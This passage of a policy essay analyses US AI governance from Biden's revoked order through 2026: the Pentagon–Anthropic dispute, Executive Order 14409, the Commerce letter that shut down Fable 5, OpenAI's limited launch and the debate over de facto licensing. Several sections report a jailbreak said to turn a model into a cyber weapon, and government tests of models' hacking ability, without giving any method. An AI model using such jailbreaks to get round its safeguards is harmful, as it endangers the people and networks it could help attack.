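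The revocation is much weaker evidence about duties in general. If Congress had written the reporting duty into law, as the Center for AI Policy had urged, Trump would have needed a majority in both houses to repeal it. Even an agency's final regulation can be hard to undo, as the export rule for model weights showed. The revocation also does not show what a president who had no quarrel with Biden would have done. Many government programmes survive because the next president does not care enough about them to end them.

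The order's revocation provides almost no evidence about whether the duties would have led to licensing if they had lasted. If the critics were right that reporting turns into licensing, and the chance of this happening was 10 percent each year, the chance of seeing no licensing in the order's 448 days would still have been about 88 percent. Someone who initially gave the critics a 50 percent chance of being right should therefore lower that estimate only to about 47 percent. Drug regulation, the comparison Reason used, took 24 years to require approval.

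If Kamala Harris, Biden's vice president, had won the 2024 election, the duties might well have continued. BIS would probably have finished its rule in 2025, and companies such as xAI would have started reporting models above the threshold. Officials would then have had regular reports on increasingly capable models and some reason to ask for more power, though it is unknown whether they would have received it. The election result kept this from being tested, although the election had very little to do with AI.

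Critics can also say that their warnings helped end the duties before the harm they predicted could happen. The pressure to end Biden's use of the Defense Production Act and the Republican platform's complaint about innovation are some evidence for this. Adam Thierer called the promise of repeal "an unsurprising backlash" to Biden's attempt to "go it alone", in remarks reprinted in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*.

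But Thierer blamed the way Biden had acted, not the risk of licensing, and neither the Republican platform nor Trump's two orders of January 2025 mentioned licensing. Trump also revoked dozens of Biden's other orders, many of them unrelated to technology, so he might have revoked this one even if nobody had predicted licensing. Criticism of the order in general probably contributed to its end, but the evidence that the warnings about licensing did so is weak.

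## Government control over model releases in 2026

In June 2026, almost 17 months after Trump revoked Biden's order, his administration made one AI company withdraw its two most powerful models and persuaded another to limit a launch to a few customers. No federal law required companies to get approval before releasing a model, and Trump had just signed an order disclaiming any licensing system.

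### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over how the armed forces could use the company's Claude models. Anthropic objected to their use for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government retaliated by putting the company on a national security blacklist, according to the Miami Herald. The Pentagon's formal term for the company was a "supply chain risk". Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and the dispute was still going on in the summer.

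The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, probably Title I, which lets the government require companies to fill its orders first. The penalty it is known to have imposed was the blacklisting. A Title I order would have been close to the opposite of a licence, because it would have forced Anthropic to supply a model rather than kept it from selling one.

The dispute showed other developers the possible consequences of a quarrel with the government. Adam Conner points out in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the government moved against Anthropic the day before OpenAI signed its own contract to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified systems.

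### Executive Order 14409

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company held it back from general sale. Only a small group of partners, such as big technology companies and banks, could use it. On 2 June Anthropic said it had given another 150 organizations access (Fortune, 2026).

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the same day. A draft that Politico published on 22 May had proposed a 90-day government review of new models, according to PPC Land (2026). Trump delayed signing it after objections from industry, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. The final order cut the review period to 30 days. Sacks and Elon Musk also opposed the final order, if the headline of RedState's *Musk and Sacks Fought It. Trump Signed the AI Order Anyway* (2026) is right.

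The official text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials until 1 August to set up a system for reviewing models. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's codebreaking and network security agency, would help build a classified test of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could ask whether a model qualified, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners.

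If Larkfield, the imaginary developer, had planned to give its new model to a few partners on 20 June, it could have let the government test the model from 21 May, 30 days earlier. If the testers had found that the model helped novices break into hospital networks, they could have asked Larkfield to delay the release, but the order gave them no power to require it. Because the 30 days came before the release to partners, the public might have waited much longer for the model.

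Trump also included a clause under which nothing in the section on new models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. The clause only stops officials from treating that section as permission to create a licence. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

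Larkfield could have worked out for itself whether it was above 10^26 operations, but it cannot tell whether it will meet a classified threshold. The law firm Linklaters warned clients about this problem and added that "Voluntary today does not mean voluntary forever", because a president can easily change an executive order.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. The Congressional Research Service wrote that the order stopped short of formal licensing and that the government might miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part.

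### The export controls of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against its use for hacking. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who said Anthropic had tested the model with the government and received approval to release it. The order's voluntary system did not exist yet, so this approval must have been informal.

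Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. The letter treated giving any foreigner access as an export, even if that foreigner worked for Anthropic in the United States. The company had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

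Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence. BIS had sent such letters fairly regularly to chip companies about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

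Lutnick joined talks by telephone on 15 June, but they ended without agreement. On 26 June he exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. He withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, after 18 days. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. In his letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to a new BIS evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted.

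### Why the government acted

Sacks gave the government's side in public. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, could turn Fable into something like a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls as a last resort after it refused. Rozenshtein (2026) adds in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

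Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic wrote that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak, and that the government had given only verbal evidence. According to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, officials had earlier tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, but the company says they never told it why.

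Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences, had not formally reviewed the letter.

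Both sides had reasons to exaggerate. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users to reassure and had filed to go public. The administration was in court against the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the letter by saying that each day proved him right to have thrown Anthropic out of his building. Without the test results, outsiders cannot tell how dangerous the jailbreak was, but export controls were a poor way to address the danger. A jailbreak works just as well for a criminal in Ohio, whom export law does not reach, and the controls stopped him only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users they covered.

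### OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. Instead it gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to. Sam Altman called this "bad news" for users and promised to work with officials to reach a general release as fast as possible. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

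The 12-day wait was more expensive for OpenAI than its length implies. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and the main staff author of Trump's AI strategy, argued in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that developers earn back their costs in the few months when a model is still among the best. After that, competitors catch up and prices fall, so every week of delay leaves less time to recover those costs. Ball has an interest in the question because of his move to OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*), but his reasoning would apply to any leading developer.

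OpenAI described the limited launch as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the June order and "a repeatable process for future model releases", according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company therefore expected the government to have some part in later launches, but the quotation does not show whether that would include a veto.

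### From Gold Eagle to the September Accord

The administration's next measures had less to do with releases. On 14 July it launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the June order had called for. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it with volunteers from industry. They use advanced AI to find flaws in important software, check them and get the most urgent ones repaired first. Gold Eagle gives officials no power to decide whether a company may release a model.

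In early August officials finished the voluntary framework for reviewing new models and kept it secret. They showed it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and some other companies on 4 August, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). On 9 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition letter urging Trump to release it. The framework was still secret on 13 October. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders did not know which models it covered, or whether a company that joined could still share its models with other governments.

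On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's new name for AI). The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that the agreement created no new legal requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

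The companies accepted deadlines when they met officials on 3 December. By 31 December they are to set up the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards in place and aim to have held a first committee meeting, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors will work for the companies, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement appoints no common government auditor. If an auditor reported that Larkfield's controls had failed, Larkfield could still release its model the next day.

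Members of Congress also proposed several bills. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of a Great American AI Act, which would outline transparency, assessment and security testing for the most advanced models. Conner sees two others, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with the president's power to restrict a model. Congress does not seem to have passed any of them.

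### Who could refuse a release

Whether any of these measures amounted to licensing depends on who could have refused a company, and by what power:

| Measure | Who could refuse | By what power | What a company could do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review under the June order | Nobody, on the text of the order | None | Decline to take part |
| Letter of 12 June | The Commerce Secretary | Export control law | Apply for a licence, negotiate or sue |
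| Request about GPT-5.6 | Nobody formally | None stated | Go ahead and risk a letter like Anthropic's |
| Gold Eagle | Nobody | None | Not applicable |
| September Accord | The company itself | Its own promise | Not applicable |

Only the letter was a licensing rule. For 18 days, it legally barred Anthropic from exporting Fable without the government's approval, which the government could have refused. It did not cover releases, and because Fable was already on sale, it worked as a recall. In theory, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans.

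OpenAI's wait closely fits the definition of de facto licensing. No law required approval, but the company, though ready to launch, held back most of the launch until officials were satisfied. Because officials had only made a request, OpenAI had no formal decision to appeal. In this respect a company can be worse off than under a licensing law, which would normally give an applicant reasons, a deadline and a way to challenge the decision in court.

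Two developers' experiences are stronger evidence of government control over releases than a single telephone call from Washington, but both occurred within one month and involved models with similar hacking abilities. If companies have regularly waited for approval since then, the rules they follow are in a document that the public cannot read.

### The argument over "de facto licensing"

Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, makes the best-developed case that Trump had created a licensing system. He concedes that no single step did so but thinks the steps together did, because the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may have it. He sees the letter to Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, which made the framework voluntary in name only.

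His argument is weakest on OpenAI's motive. He is "certain" that the company took note of what had happened to Anthropic. That is very likely, but it does not show that OpenAI agreed to a short delay because of fear. A company that has Pentagon contracts and wants a good relationship with the government might have agreed anyway.

Commentators with quite different politics concluded that the US now had a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had worried about Biden's order. A post on its site, *What Should Be Done* (2026), described the June order as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The post's main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Timothy B. Lee had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic or making a new policy for the whole industry. In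 *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), he concluded from the news about OpenAI that the policy applied to the whole industry.

The administration says that developers take part by choice. The order's text supports this, and so does the Accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a move in the other direction, towards light regulation. But Kessler weakened the claim in his July testimony. When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's path. This conceded most of his critics' point, because he was describing a power to punish companies that do not volunteer.

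Some critics accepted government control in principle but objected to secrecy and discretion. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic wrote in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Conner imagines officials choosing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. Anderljung and colleagues had warned in 2023 that the power to hold back a model could serve narrow political interests, and such favoritism is very hard to detect when a scheme has no published criteria.

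A related objection is that the government went straight from no legal restriction to the harshest one. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Martijn Rasser argues that the United States has neither a standard process for judging the risks of advanced models nor proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. A proportionate response in June might have been to make Anthropic block the technique within a week.

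### Doubts about the legal authority

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorizes temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other, a BIS regulation, lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Lawyers at Mayer Brown thought the reported hacking abilities gave the worry about foreign intelligence some factual basis, but they found no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreigner in every country.

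The harder problem is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer in Toronto who asks Fable a question receives only an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's machines. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it. Even Biden's export rule for model weights did not restrict online access.

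The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also compares chatbots with ordinary software. Showing a foreigner in the United States a program's source code, the version people write and read, can count as an export. Giving them the compiled program, the version a machine runs, does not, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could reply that a rival can train a copy of a model on its answers, a technique called distillation. But if the chance of reconstructing source code does not make a compiled program a controlled export, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should do so for a chatbot.

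Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. He thought its legal framework, unlike the one behind the blacklisting, was at least plausible on its face, because export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify. That would justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute.

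Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the letter exceeded the government's authority. Lutnick withdrew the letter a week later, so the court may never rule on that question. Anthropic itself had complied and negotiated. The law does limit licensing by executive action, but legal challenges take months, and a company losing money every day its model is off the market has a strong reason to settle first.

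### Whether this came from Biden's order

Some observers saw a family resemblance between the two presidents' orders. PPC Land called their underlying logic "structurally identical", since both presidents wanted the government to have a view of powerful models before the public got them. The Congressional Research Service also noted that some of the tasks were similar. A resemblance can come from a shared problem, however, so the details matter more:

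| | Biden's reporting duties | Trump's June order | Letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | The president's general authority, with no act named | Export Control Reform Act and BIS regulations |
| Trigger | 10^26 operations in training | Secret tests of hacking ability | A reported jailbreak |
| Lead agency | BIS | NSA, Treasury and Homeland Security | BIS |
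| Information used | Reports by the developer | Government tests of the model | A partner's demonstration and the government's own assessment |
| Effect on a release | None | Delay if the developer agrees | No foreign access without a licence |

Lutnick's letter and the executive order's reporting duties had unrelated legal bases. The letter relied on a 2018 export statute, and its legality did not depend on Biden's order. The trigger was also new. Officials acted because Anthropic had built a model that was very good at hacking and somebody claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. The size of the training run played no known part.

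The two BIS entries in the table are less connected than they look. The bureau collected reports from AI developers because it already surveyed defense industries, and it sent the letter to Anthropic because it already ran export controls. The answers it received to its January 2024 survey could not have described Mythos, which came more than two years later.

CAISI, which dates from Biden's time, is better evidence that the 2026 controls grew out of the order. Its staff took part in the June talks with Anthropic, and Kessler described it as where the department assesses models. Without it, the department would have had fewer people able to judge a jailbreak, and might have hesitated longer or acted on even less evidence.

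But CAISI grew out of voluntary testing, not the reporting duties. Trump's officials also gave NIST, its parent agency, only a supporting role under the June order. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* is partly a complaint about this and urges Congress to put CAISI in charge of evaluation. If the United States had been moving from reporting to licensing, the office that knew the developers best would probably be in the lead.

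Conner mentions Biden's order only to say that its requirements were small compared with Trump's program. The events of June are much easier to explain by Mythos's capabilities than by the order's reporting duties, which had ended in January 2025.

### What the critics of 2023 made of it

It is unclear whether Reason's writer, Ng, Thierer or Huddleston think the events of 2026 confirmed their warnings. The loudest complaints came from other people, who blamed Trump's order or Lutnick's letter rather than Biden's reporting duties.

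The post from the Foundation for American Innovation claims a successful prediction. Its author had argued when Trump signed the June order that it would work as involuntary licensing, and wrote on 26 June that "This analysis has proven correct." That forecast was only a few weeks old and concerned Trump's order rather than Executive Order 14110. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the same foundation, came closer in 2023, when he expected the government to block the release of a model that failed a safety test. Lutnick did something similar after a model's safeguards reportedly failed, although he used export law and the model was already on sale.

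Some commentators on the right distrusted the assurances in Trump's order from the start. The Blaze's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026) mocked the White House for working so hard to describe what the order was not. Sacks fought the order's voluntary review, but ten days later he defended the export controls that forced a shutdown.

Among the 2023 critics, Thierer made the argument that best fits the events of 2026. He had expected officials to govern AI through informal threats. Lutnick carried out his threat against Anthropic, and two weeks later OpenAI complied after only a request. Thierer feared this from Biden's officials, but his argument did not depend on anyone filing a report.
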